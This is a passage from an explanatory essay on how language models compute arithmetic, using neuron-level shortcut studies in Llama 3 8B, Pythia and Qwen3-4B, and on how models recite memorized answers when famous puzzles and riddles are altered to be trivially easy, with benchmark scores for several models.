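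In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the neurons in that layer, were enough to produce most of the correct answers. The researchers then checked whether each neuron responded to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result within a certain range. They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern.

A matching pattern could be a coincidence, so the researchers also switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. A model can still answer correctly without one shortcut because several others usually support the same answer. When the researchers switched off neurons for many of the patterns that applied to a problem, accuracy fell much further.

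In Pythia, at least, the shortcuts that handle these ordinary sums were the main source of correct answers from the earliest saved copy that could do arithmetic reasonably well, so they did not replace a better method. Switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero in every copy.

Nikankin and colleagues also asked why the shortcuts sometimes fail. They compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had slightly more matching neurons, but together these neurons gave the correct answer less support. The model seems to have used the same mechanism in both cases, with a weaker effect on the problems it got wrong. A test of the fallback hypothesis needs a similar comparison with the problems sorted by size or rarity, which the researchers did not do.

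The findings may not extend to long numbers. All four models can read a number such as 226 as a single token and write the answer as another. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model with a token for each digit might work differently, because column addition depends on separating the digits. They also chose the list of patterns themselves, so they could have missed a more unified method that people would not recognize.

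Qwen3-4B does read single digits, and Wen and colleagues found that as it wrote each one, a probe could recover the sum of the digits in that column, usually even when the model went on to write the wrong answer. When they used probes to reconstruct the answer, they got 96.0% of the digits right if they supplied the true carry, and 90.5% if they supplied the true column sum instead. So the model mostly had trouble with the carry.

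They also pushed the model's internal activity toward a higher or lower carry. This changed the digit the model wrote, and a smaller push was enough when the carry potential was already close to a whole number. The result supports their account better than probes alone could, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

Neither study compared how a model handles numbers it has seen often with how it handles numbers it has hardly seen. That experiment seems feasible with an open model. A researcher could find the neurons that matter for short sums, switch them off, and see whether accuracy on long sums falls too. If it didn't fall, the model would have to be using other parts of the network for long sums. Gemini 2.5 Pro's erratic results on long additions would be a good reason to try this, but outsiders can't inspect that model.

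### Reciting the answer to a famous puzzle

When a problem is unfamiliar, a model may also recall the answer to a specific problem that looks similar, rather than turn to a general rule as the fallback hypothesis predicts. In one well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? The answer is no, and the proof takes some thought.

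Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all of them will be maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly said yes, but it adapted the proof from the original puzzle instead of pointing out this simple solution. The researchers made 97 such "unpuzzles" by changing a few words or numbers in famous puzzles to make the answer obvious. Every model did worse on the easy versions:

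| Model | Original puzzles correct (%) | Altered puzzles correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |

The altered puzzles are about as long as the originals and much easier, so neither error accumulation nor difficulty can explain the drop. They are also much rarer, but rarity alone doesn't explain it either. The models did worse because the altered puzzles resembled familiar ones. For 64 of the altered puzzles, the researchers wrote another version with the same logic in a different setting. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who change teams. These versions were also new, but all nine models did better on them. Scores rose from 50% to 59% for o1 and from 53% to 70% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

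The written solutions also suggest recall. For 22 of the 97 altered puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution nearly identical to the one for the original puzzle.

Newer models still make this mistake, at least when they answer without extended reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation because Monday is three days after Friday.

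The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right compared with 50.5% of the real ones. The drop varied across the nine models and was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. They could have been following a general rule of thumb that anything worded like a riddle has a clever answer. To test for memory of particular riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue. Models that could complete more of the riddles almost word for word also solved more of them. The better a model remembered a given riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong. A general habit of looking for tricks would not explain that link, so recall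 of specific riddles must play some part.

In a size sweep, the researcher can similarly check whether each wrong answer would be correct for a more common instance with similar wording or numbers. GPT-3 made this kind of error when it answered 99999999 after one of the numbers had lost a digit. A researcher who looked only for missed carries and estimates would not have recognized it.
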